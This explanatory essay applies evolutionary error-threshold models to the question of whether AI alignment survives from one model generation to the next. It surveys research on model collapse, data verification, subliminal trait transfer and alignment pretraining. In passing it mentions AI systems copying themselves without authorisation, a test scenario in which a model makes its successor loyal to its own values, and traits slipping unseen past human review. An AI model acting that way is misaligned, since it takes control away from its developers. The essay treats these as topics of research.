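They could do this because the languages had shrunk from 27 words to two in one chain, four in two others and five in the last. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was *tuge* and everything that spiralled was *poi*, whatever its colour. Anyone who had learned those rules could name a new picture correctly. High copying fidelity late in a chain is therefore weak evidence that the original content has survived. Someone who measured only the last few handovers could find no errors, even though the language no longer distinguished a red square from a blue one.

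In a second experiment, the researchers changed only the training data. If a word applied to several pictures, they kept one at random and left the others out of the learner's training. The learners didn't know about this filter. After ten generations, their languages still had 12 to 23 words, and many of the words had parts. One language had separate pieces for colour, shape and movement, with a single exception, so it could be both easy to learn and precise. Transmission error also fell, by 0.43.

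The filter is a form of selection because it removed most of an ambiguous word's chances to pass to the next person. It changed what the chains kept, even though the task felt the same to the participants. Similar learners produced vague words in one experiment and compound words in the other, which suggests that the result was not just a copy of their native language. But the filter checked only for ambiguity. It did nothing to preserve the original words, and it could not have detected a change in a clear word's meaning.

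### Choosing whom to learn from

People outside the laboratory can also choose their teachers. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, tested this choice with 3,450 participants in 20 populations of 12 generations each. According to the description quoted by Bownds (2022), participants saw six images and had to put them into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. Comparing two images swapped them if they were in the wrong order, and participants earned more for using fewer comparisons.

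Six images can be put in 720 orders. Checking every pair takes 15 comparisons, and no method can guarantee the right order in fewer than ten. A more efficient method is usually harder to work out by watching someone use it, because each comparison depends on the results of earlier ones. Several populations might therefore discover a good method and fail to pass it on.

Participants in Thompson and colleagues' experiment discovered several known sorting algorithms. Complex algorithms persisted when people could choose whom to learn from, but frequently died out when they could not. As one would expect from the iterated-learning results, populations without that choice converged on methods that were easy to learn and pass on, though these methods performed worse.

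Choice helps for the same reason selection does in Eigen's model. Successful users of a method can attract enough learners to make up for those who get it wrong. In this task, the experimenters rewarded exactly what they wanted, which was fewer comparisons. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selection can preserve something hard to copy, but only when people can recognise the better version.

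### A threshold for a shared grammar

Unlike an efficient method in Thompson and colleagues' task, a grammar is useful only if other people share it. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Grammar Acquisition*, Komarova, Niyogi and Nowak (2001) studied how accurately children must learn for a population to keep a common grammar. Nowak (2002) compared the mathematics with Eigen's in *From Quasispecies to Universal Grammar*.

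Let xⱼ be the share of people who speak grammar j, and Qᵢⱼ the probability that someone who learns from a speaker of grammar i ends up with grammar j. The payoff fᵢ measures how well speakers of grammar i understand others and make themselves understood, averaged over everyone they might meet. The shares change according to

dxⱼ/dt = Σ xᵢ fᵢ Qᵢⱼ − φxⱼ,

where the sum runs over all grammars i, and φ is the average payoff in the population. The first term counts new speakers of grammar j, including those who learned it by mistake from someone with another grammar. Subtracting φxⱼ keeps the shares adding up to 1.

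Selection here favors people who communicate better. They leave more learners, either because they have more children or because others are more likely to imitate them. Eigen's equation has the same form, but his replication rates are fixed, while a grammar's replication rate rises with the number of people who speak it.

In the simplest version, two people with the same grammar always understand each other, and two with different grammars do so a fraction c of the time. Every learner gets the teacher's grammar right with probability Q, and mistakes fall evenly on all the others. If one grammar has a share x and the rest of the population is spread thinly over a great many, the common grammar has a payoff of c + (1 − c)x and each of the rare ones has about c. The average payoff is then c + (1 − c)x². For the common grammar to hold its share, the payoff of its speakers, reduced by learning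 errors, must equal that average:

Q(c + (1 − c)x) = c + (1 − c)x².

This quadratic equation has a solution only if

Q ≥ 2√c / (1 + √c).

The right-hand side is the coherence threshold. It is about 83% if people with different grammars understand each other half of the time. It falls to about 48% if they understand each other only a tenth of the time, because a shared grammar then gives its speakers a much larger advantage.

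With c at one half, the equation gives these shares:

| Learning accuracy, Q | Stable share of the common grammar | Share a grammar needs before it can spread |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 6% |
| 90% | 77% | 13% |
| 85% | 60% | 25% |
| 83% | 46% | 37% |
| 82% | no common grammar | none is enough |

In Eigen's two-class model, the master sequence's share of the population shrinks smoothly to zero as the error rate approaches the threshold. By contrast, more than 40% of the population still speaks the common grammar just above its threshold. Below it, the grammar collapses, because each loss of speakers also reduces the advantage of those who remain.

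A temporary drop in learning accuracy can permanently deprive a population of a common grammar, because restoring the old accuracy isn't enough to bring one back. At 90% accuracy, a grammar would have to reach 13% of the population before it could grow by itself, and none comes near that when people are divided among many grammars. With 1,000 possible grammars, a tiny lead would begin to grow by itself only at an accuracy of about 99.9%. Between 83% and about 99.9%, there are two basins of attraction, so the population can stay with or without a common grammar, depending on its history.

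A learner needs more evidence when more grammars are possible. Suppose there are 1,000, each example sentence rules out half of the wrong ones, and the learner picks at random from those that fit every example. She gets the right grammar 79% of the time after 11 sentences and 89% of the time after 12. This population would therefore need at least 12 examples to keep a common grammar. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible grammars, so with a million of them she would need 22.

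Selection of this kind rewards agreement, and any grammar would do equally well if everyone spoke it. The threshold therefore determines whether a population can keep a common grammar, but the grammar it keeps may not be the best one available. If AI systems favoured successors mainly for working well with existing systems, a similar process could keep the systems consistent with one another without keeping them aligned with their developers.

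These results assume an infinite population. Komarova and Nowak (2003), in *Language dynamics in finite populations*, found that the results are still excellent approximations for finite populations, which need slightly more accurate learning to stay coherent. When the researchers removed selection for communication, only finite populations could have a common grammar. This is a direct counterpart of genetic drift. In a small group, most people may happen to learn, through a few intermediaries, from the same speaker. They then share a grammar by chance, and after enough further learning errors, another grammar can replace it in the same way.

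## What is copied, what varies and what selects in AI development

A chemist can apply Eigen's condition σQ > 1 to RNA by counting how many copies a molecule leaves and how many of them are accurate. It's less clear what to count for the alignment of an AI system, because a model doesn't produce its successor by copying itself. Developers build the successor with the old model's help, and the old model can influence the new one in several ways.

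### What one generation passes to the next

| Channel | How it carries behaviour | How errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The successor starts from its predecessor's trained weights | Further training changes behaviour that nobody meant to change |
| Generated training data | The successor learns from its predecessor's answers and reasoning | Unwanted habits get past the filters |
| Reward models and judges | They score the successor's answers during training | They reward something slightly different from what developers want |
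| Written specifications | They describe the behaviour that training should produce | The wording is ambiguous or out of date |
| Code | It selects data and runs the training and tests | A bug or a harmful edit changes what the successor learns |
| Research decisions | They settle which methods and data developers use | A misleading result or bad advice leads to a worse method |

A reward model is a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, and a judge is an AI model that grades answers against written criteria.

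In the simplest lineages, models inherit mainly through their weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a family tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent. Each child starts with its parent's weights, and developers then fine-tune it (train it further) on one new task.

A company's flagship models don't have to form such a tree. If developers start again from fresh weights, the successor inherits no weights from older models, but one of them may still have written its training data and another may have graded its answers. The successor then has several parents, like the learners in Enquist and colleagues' model. One parent can pass on correctly what another got wrong, but only if they don't share the same fault.

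The terms of Eigen's model can now be matched to AI development, though some of the matches are loose.

| In Eigen's model | In AI development | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Master sequence | An aligned system | It need not be the variant that leaves the most successors |
| Copying fidelity, Q | The chance that a successor is as aligned as its predecessor | Developers can estimate it only through tests |
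| Master's advantage, σ | Successors built from an aligned system for each one built from a misaligned system | It depends on whether anyone can tell the two apart |
| Population size, N | The number of candidate systems or lineages | It is often very small |
| Back mutation | Training that happens to restore alignment | It may be common |

Suppose one successor in twenty loses its alignment, so that Q is 95%. Selection can maintain alignment only if aligned systems leave at least 5.3% more successors than misaligned ones. If developers can't tell them apart, σ is 1, and the aligned share shrinks by a twentieth in each generation. If misaligned systems are more popular, σ is below 1 and the decline is faster.

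Release tests, user demand and developers' choices all affect σ. A release test raises σ if aligned systems pass more often than misaligned ones, though tests miss some misalignment. Demand can favour traits that have little to do with alignment. Forethought's essay *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI found hard to withdraw because users were attached to its mannerisms. Developers may also build on a system because it is cheaper or more capable.

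Researchers disagree about how much control people have over this selection. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the open environment selects. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because people have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may never see a rare catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but conceded that evolution had not produced this ability.

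Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls. These would mark where Darwinian evolution becomes a concern, unlike Eigen's error threshold, which marks where selection can no longer preserve what is being copied. The rest of this comparison covers company lineages, because they are much closer to the breeder case.

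### Where AI lineages differ from genomes

An RNA molecule risks an error every time it replicates, but a company can deploy a million copies of a model without changing a single weight, because computers can check that two files are identical. Wide deployment therefore doesn't erode alignment the way repeated replication degrades a sequence. Errors come from retraining, so the formula Qⁿ still applies if n counts rounds of training rather than copies.

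Some copies are deliberately inexact. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. One IBM model had 18 direct descendants, of which five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized, meaning their weights were rounded to save memory. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tuned.

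Developers can also keep old checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. In Eigen's model, a long master sequence that dies out almost never returns, but a developer who finds a fault in version 7 and traces it to version 3 can reload version 2. This makes permanent loss less likely and can reverse a click of Muller's ratchet. However, the developer has to notice the fault, identify a sound version and give up five versions' worth of improvements. The balance between loss and recovery, r/(r + 1 − Q), therefore still applies, and r depends on how often developers find faults and are willing to go back.

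#### Alignment has no alphabet

Eigen could write Q = q^L because a molecule has L symbols and copying errors occur independently in each. Alignment has no such symbols. Many changes to a model's weights may leave its alignment unchanged, and a small set of training examples may change its behaviour in many situations. Forethought suggests this broad change could happen because a model trained to give certain answers learns to be the kind of character who would give them.

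Suppose alignment consists of 20 traits, each with a 99% chance of surviving a generation. If the traits fail independently, all 20 have an 82% chance of surviving one generation and a 13% chance of surviving ten. If they always fail together, those chances rise to 99% and 90%, but any failure removes all 20 at once. The limit on message length doesn't carry over to alignment, but the condition σQ > 1 can still apply if Q is the chance that the whole system is copied intact.

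Q may not be constant, even if it is defined without an alphabet. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) compares changes to AI architectures with mutations in organisms, and reports that a larger share of changes is harmful in more optimised systems. In language models built on the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the effects of changes became more concentrated in later generations. Results for Mamba, a younger family of architectures, were mixed. If alignment behaved similarly, heavily tuned systems would be easier to damage by accident. But the study concerns changes to architectures, and an architecture can perform well without the resulting model being aligned.

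#### Few lineages, and errors in common

The two-class model assumes an infinite population, but only a few companies train the most capable models. If each generation has one candidate and nobody retrains it, the lineage is like a population of one molecule, and Qⁿ applies. Loss by chance is more likely in small populations, so the results on genetic drift apply to AI development better than the exact position of Eigen's threshold does.

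Training more candidates helps if their errors are independent. If four candidates each have an independent 10% chance of losing their alignment, all four fail only once in 10,000 generations. If the fault comes from data they share, all four can fail as often as once in ten generations.

Laufer and colleagues found signs that changes to related models have common causes. If developers changed each fine-tuned model independently and at random, two models with the same parent would differ more from each other than from the parent, because two sets of changes would separate them instead of one. On Hugging Face, these siblings were more like each other than like their parent. Fine-tuned models also tended to have more permissive licences and shorter documentation than their parents, and to support only English where their parents supported many languages.

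The researchers measured the resemblance between sibling models from the models' descriptions, not their behaviour. Labelling may explain part of it, since two siblings' descriptions can both name their parent as the base model, while the parent's own description does not. The finding is still a reason not to treat many related models as many independent chances to preserve alignment.

#### Changes with a direction

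AI systems can inherit what earlier ones learned and improve by design, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in its announcement of *Evolvable AI*. Biological mutations are mostly undirected. The random changes described in the first section typically take a lineage ten steps from its starting point in a hundred generations, but changes in a single direction would take it a hundred steps. Directed change therefore makes the loss of alignment less likely if developers aim at the right target and more likely if they don't.

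Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled this mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and individuals who choose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 80% of its members choose it, because a lineage whose members all make the same choice dies out the first time that choice fails. Lo and Zhao compared three ways for a population to reach the best mixture after the environment changes: natural selection alone, natural selection combined with learning that members pass on, and members generating several variants of themselves and keeping the best. When learning is effective enough, the third method is the fastest and natural selection alone is the slowest.

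They then gave the individuals a faulty evaluator. If it treats 70% as the ideal share for the first action, the lineage moves towards 70%, where its typical growth is about 2.5% per generation below the best possible. Testing more variants only gets it there sooner, and its measured performance improves along the way. Selection between lineages can correct the error because it acts on actual offspring, not on the evaluator's scores, but this may take a long time.

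This is attraction, with the evaluator's target as the attractor, so the results on iterated learning broadly apply. However, successive AI models may not converge exactly to the prior, because they don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule or share a prior.

#### New tasks for each successor

In Eigen's model, the environment and the replication rates stay the same, so a perfect copy of the master is as good as the original. An AI successor usually gets harder work and more freedom than its predecessor. A rule such as "ask before deleting a file" may be enough for a system that edits one document, but it may not make clear what a system that manages a company's backups should do. So even a perfect copy of the old behaviour can fall short of what overseers intend.

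This makes loss more likely and inductive bias more important, because the old examples provide little information about the new situations. Selection for past behaviour doesn't guarantee how a system will behave on the new task, since no earlier system faced it.

### Networks that copied their own blueprints

The closest literal counterparts to Eigen's molecules are the small neural networks in Shvartzman and Ram (2024), *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*. The experiment ran a population of 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network had a blueprint of 100 zeros and ones, which a separate, unchanging network translated into computer code that set the network's layers and how it trained. Networks did not inherit weights, so each one started with random weights and learned from scratch.

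Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy strings of 100 zeros and ones. It then copied its own blueprint, and any mistakes became mutations in its offspring. Networks that recognised digits more accurately left more offspring on average, and offspring whose code didn't run were removed. An inherited setting divided each network's training between the two tasks, so copying accuracy could also evolve.

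In the first 15 generations, the networks averaged between two and seven errors per copy. By the last 500, the average was 0.04, a rate at which about 96% of copies are perfect. Some of the mutations behind this improvement made the networks slightly less accurate on the digits, but they reduced copying errors by much more. Selection had improved copying fidelity, which Eigen's model holds constant.

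One mutation had the opposite effect. It moved a layer from copying to digit recognition, which raised digit accuracy from 93% to 96%. But copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and only about 6% of the offspring had code that ran. One offspring survived with six further mutations, which undid the change and restored accurate copying.

Over the whole experiment, lethal mutations became less common and nearly harmless ones more common. Shvartzman and Ram plausibly interpret this as survival of the flattest, but they didn't run contests between steep and flat populations at different mutation rates, as Wilke's group did with Avida. They also found that giving the networks random images instead of digits made copying errors 2.3 times as frequent, so unfamiliar input on one task could disrupt the other.

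These networks had at most two million weights, while large language models have billions, and the researchers trained them directly to copy. A more important difference is that a badly copied blueprint often produced code that wouldn't run, so selection removed it immediately, whereas a misaligned language model can run normally and do its job well. The experiment therefore shows that selection can improve fidelity when errors cause visible failures, but it doesn't show that this would happen for alignment.

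### Reasons to expect behaviour to persist

Forethought argues that four sources of inertia could make the behaviour developers choose for today's models last much longer than they intend. OpenAI writes its specification of model behaviour for the next three months at most, and Anthropic expects its own specification to change in important ways.

Training data can pass behaviour from one model to the next without anyone intending it. Developers often train new models on successful answers from old ones, and those answers may convey attitudes as well as skills. New models are also trained on what people have written online about earlier ones. Forethought expects developers to be able to correct specific, easily noticed behaviours with new training data, but thinks general attitudes could be much harder to change.

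Companies have their own reasons to keep a specification. Revising it means getting lawyers, researchers and managers to agree again, and perhaps rebuilding the training process. The existing version has also been used in billions of conversations, so its problems are better known than those of a replacement. Users get used to a model's behaviour, and programmers write software that relies on it. For example, an app may have no filter of its own because the model reliably refuses harmful requests. The public may also come to expect a trait such as political impartiality and object if a company removes it.

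These pressures suggest that Q could be high, at least for established behaviour in familiar uses, but they would also preserve mistakes. As in the two-state chain from the previous section, inertia raises the long-run share of good systems only if it protects good behaviour more than bad. Forethought thinks public expectations probably do this, but doesn't claim the same for training data or company habits.

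A specification can also stay in use after it has stopped being suitable. Forethought imagines a model's intelligence doubling every week for two or three months as each version helps design the next. Under pressure, the people in charge might keep the old specification because it seems the cautious choice. After eight to thirteen doublings, rules written for a modest assistant would govern a far more powerful system. The text would have been copied perfectly, but the system might no longer be aligned, because its overseers could want something different from a system with those abilities.

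### An assumed rate of drift

Where Forethought expects persistence, some economists assume steady decay. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as a quantity τ between 0 and 1 that changes according to

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − τηΔm.

T is the human effort that goes into steering and checking AI systems. Δm measures how far the tasks that AI can cheaply do exceed those that people can afford to check, and counts as zero if there is no excess. The parameter η sets how quickly this gap erodes alignment. With no human effort and a constant gap, alignment decays exponentially. Otherwise it settles at

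τ* = T/(T + ηΔm).

This is the formula r/(r + 1 − Q) from the first section, with human effort T in place of recovery and ηΔm in place of the error rate. The equation does not include competing variants, so it has no error threshold, and any constant effort preserves some alignment. If ηΔm is 0.1, for example, alignment settles at 50% when T is 0.1 and at 83% when T is 0.5.

Catalini and colleagues add a penalty for using AI to check AI, because a checker built like the system it checks may share its blind spots. The penalty multiplies η by a factor much larger than one. If that factor were ten and the true gap stayed the same, the 83% would fall to 33%, even if the checks seemed to be going well. In a fuller version of the model, training on human-written material supports alignment, and training on other systems' outputs dilutes that support.

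The equation assumes that alignment drifts whenever AI can do more than people can check. Catalini and colleagues use it to draw illustrative curves, but they don't derive η from observed changes between successive models. A lineage with the inertia Forethought describes might have an η close to zero, in which case even a wide gap would erode its alignment very slowly.

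## Measured inheritance between language models

Catalini and colleagues had to assume a rate of drift, because measuring one would require tracking alignment from each model to its successor. Most experiments in which models learn from other models measure something other than alignment, usually how well the latest model predicts human text. A few recent experiments track a trait, such as a preference for wolves or a tendency to choose misaligned actions, through a single transfer from one model to another.

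### Model collapse

The best-known result dates from when developers began to worry that the web was filling up with AI-generated text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model predict the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and continued to the ninth generation. They ran the chain five times.

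The researchers measured perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning on real text and 34 after. In chains that kept none of the original data, later models did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

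One prompt was about building medieval parish churches. The first model continued it with a garbled but recognisable passage about architecture, while the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Because the later models repeated themselves so much, Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition, but this made the models worse.

They attribute the decline mainly to sampling. If a kind of text makes up a share q of a model's output, a dataset of M items drawn from that model will contain none of it with probability (1 − q)^M. For a kind that appears once per M items on average, this probability is about 37%. Later models then have no examples of it to learn from.

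In the simplest version of their theory, each model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly. This is genetic drift among equally fit variants, with M as the population size. The chain always ends with a single kind of item, and each kind's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. These learners have no inductive bias, so the chain does not return towards a prior.

The same thing happens to a bell curve when each generation estimates the mean and variance from n samples of the previous generation's curve. The variance eventually shrinks to zero, however large n is. It typically halves in about 69 generations with 100 samples, and in about 690 with 1,000.

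### Why keeping old data changes the outcome

In those chains, each new dataset replaced the old one, except for the 10% kept in the second version. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that data are more likely to accumulate, since nobody deletes the existing web when a new model comes out. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation started from fresh weights and learned either from the previous model's stories alone or from all the stories so far, including the originals.

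The error on test stories rose over the generations when new stories replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. This held for every model size and both sampling temperatures tested. Under replacement, the error rose faster at the lower temperature, which makes a model pick less likely tokens less often. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which also favours likely continuations, so their method may have sped up the loss of rare text.

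GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from AI models. Training every generation on the same fixed data protected the later models, and that data didn't have to be written by humans.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a chain of linear models, each of which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the first model's average squared error. If data are replaced, the error at generation n is

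E × n.

If data accumulate, it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64 E. The outputs that carry the noise of generation i make up a fraction 1/i of the dataset when they enter it. Their effect on the model is therefore i times smaller, and their effect on the squared error i² times smaller.

| Generation | Latest outputs only | Latest outputs only, in a growing dataset | All data kept |
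|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of E. In the middle column, each generation discards the old data but generates enough new data to match the dataset size in the last column. The error still grows slowly without limit, so dataset size cannot be the full explanation. By generation 100, the original data make up only 1% of the accumulated set, but they still limit the error, partly because every earlier generation also learned from them.

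Accumulating data worked less well in some experiments than in others. In a model that generates pictures of faces, the error still rose, though far more slowly than without accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

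How much original data is enough? Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, considered a model that developers repeatedly fine-tune on a fixed real dataset plus λ generated items for each real one. They proved that retraining is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the gap between the data and the best model the architecture allows, and L and α describe the shape of the training objective near that model. If the architecture can represent the data perfectly, ε is zero, and the condition allows up to one generated item for every two real ones. The distance from the best model is then multiplied each round by at most λ/(1 − λ), which is one third when λ is a quarter. In the terms used earlier, the best model is an attractor. The proof covers only starting points close to it, so it doesn't apply to a chain that begins with a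 poor model.

The condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues didn't show that it is necessary. One of their image generators stayed stable on a set of small photographs even with as many generated images as real ones. On faces, the same type of model was stable only with λ below about one half. Every model retrained only on its own images got worse. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) reports that even a small amount of clean data reduces the damage.

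Developers who collect text from the web usually can't tell which of it came from a model, so they can't set λ. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) studies this case and proposes detecting the generated text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, which argues that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. The 2024 warning therefore applies mainly to developers who discard their old data and don't check what they add.

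### Checking generated data

Checking can help even if nobody corrects the generated answers. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a task with two possible answers, in which a model labels examples and a verifier decides which labels to keep. Let p be the share of wrong labels, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a correct label, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Correct labels still outnumber wrong ones after the check if

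(1 − p)φ > pψ, or p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

For the simple classifiers in the proof, trained on unlimited data, this limit is a sharp threshold. A model that learns from the surviving labels becomes perfectly accurate below the limit and gets everything wrong above it. With no verifier, the limit is 50% wrong labels. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%.

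This looks like Eigen's threshold, with φ/ψ as the advantage of the good variant and 1 − p as the copying fidelity. Eigen's condition is stricter because his master sequence has to make up for all its faulty copies, while the correct labels only have to outnumber the wrong ones. Like the earlier learners who averaged several demonstrators, a model that pools many examples can be more accurate than any of its sources, unless those sources make the same errors.

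Feng and colleagues then trained a transformer to compute eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first attempt was within 1% of the right answer on about 20% of problems. Its 50 top-rated candidate answers included a correct one 60% of the time, but the answer it rated most likely was correct only 19% of the time. The model could therefore produce good training data but not identify it. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. By the formula, their break-even point corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and just over half of the wrong ones.

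Feng and colleagues found that a better model can be a worse verifier of news summaries. They had Llama-2 write summaries and tested several ways of choosing which ones to train on. Choosing those closest to human summaries worked best. Letting Llama-2 choose from its own summaries also produced a model that beat the original, but letting Llama-3 choose worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama-3 writes better summaries. They attribute this to Llama-3's weaker correlation with Llama-2, which wrote the text.

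None of these experiments measured alignment. *Technohybridism* (2026) says this research studies a model's output distribution and judges it by quality, and *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* notes that most studies score perplexity or test loss. A model could lose its knowledge of medieval churches and still do what its developers intend. It could also learn to deceive its developers without getting worse at predicting human text. Knowledge and alignment might be lost together where good behaviour depends on rare examples, such as what to do on discovering that a user is covering up a crime. Such examples would be among the first to disappear from a sampled dataset, though this is an extrapolation from the theory.

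### A trait in a list of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that have no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. The experimenter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tunes a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but in some cases it names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

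Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains how this is possible when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose that training moves the teacher's weights by a small step δ. Its outputs on some inputs, say number sequences, change by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that relates small changes in the weights to changes in those outputs. Now train the student to match the teacher's outputs on the same inputs. With squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

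δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which can't be negative. So whatever the inputs are, the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, and never away. If the teacher's step was a step of gradient descent towards liking cats, the student's step can't reduce its liking for cats, at least to a first approximation.

A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the effect. Suppose that a alone determines how much the model likes cats, while its number output is a + b. The teacher's a rises by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. A student that starts from the same weights and matches this output by gradient descent raises a and b by a half each, so its liking for cats grows half as much as the teacher's. The starting weights have to match because a student whose number output was b − a instead would lower a to match the teacher, and would like cats less.

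In this example, a third model that starts from the original weights and learns from the student's numbers also ends up with half of the original trait, so the loss happens only at the first handover. With a limited number of sampled outputs, noise would add further changes at each step.

The theorem gives the direction of a small step but not its size, and real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled numbers, so the strength of the effect has to be measured experimentally. Nief and colleagues tested it mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset. They trained most students with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's weights and learning a small correction to add to them. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be.

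The trait transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, with cats peaking at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, but it never transferred for dolphins. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The table shows the share of answers that mention wolves after training at rank 32. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9% of answers.

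| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

When the prompts didn't match, the result depended mostly on the test prompt and hardly at all on the training prompt, so those figures probably reflect the prompts themselves. Nief and colleagues also switched off the correction at the single word "Qwen" in the prompt, which removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

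They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA and an unstable channel for passing on traits. This is well supported for Qwen but less certain for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works. Even a fragile channel matters to a developer who relies on reading the training data, since the number sequences contain nothing a reader would object to. Nief and colleagues report a more promising safeguard from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect vanished when they left out of training the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions.

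The teacher's liking for wolves came from an instruction and isn't misalignment. The experiments show that a trait can pass through apparently unrelated data, but they don't provide a value of Q for alignment. The channel also requires shared starting weights. It could operate when a company fine-tunes several versions of one base model on each other's outputs, but the theorem wouldn't cover a successor trained from fresh weights.

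### Text about AI systems

A successor with fresh weights still learns from what people and other models have written about AI. To test whether this text affects alignment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems taking misaligned actions for one version and aligned actions for the other.

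They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered scenarios from only some of the questions, so that the researchers could test whether the effect generalised to the rest.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
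|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Extra aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the 45% and 51% are weak evidence of what those models tend to do. The misaligned examples had only a small effect on the covered scenarios and none on the others. The low rates after training on aligned examples are much stronger evidence, particularly the 6% on scenarios the documents didn't cover.

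Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to act as a helpful and safe assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with extra aligned examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model with extra *misaligned* examples now also did better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Adding such text in other ways did leave a lasting increase in misalignment.

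For lineages, this is evidence that text can shift a new model's initial inductive bias, which Tice and colleagues call its alignment prior. The researchers shifted it deliberately, having six existing AI models write nearly 15 million documents to order, so the aligned examples reflect what the researchers asked for and not necessarily the alignment of the models that wrote them. The result still supports Forethought's argument that writing about earlier systems can influence later ones. It also gives developers a way to repair alignment, especially since adding the documents only in the last 10% of this training gave most of the benefit, and the approach lowered scores on general capability tests by at most four percentage points.

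The outcome measure is limited because a multiple-choice answer shows only which action the model predicts an AI assistant would take. An agent with real access to its successor's training code might behave differently.

### Chains of generated text

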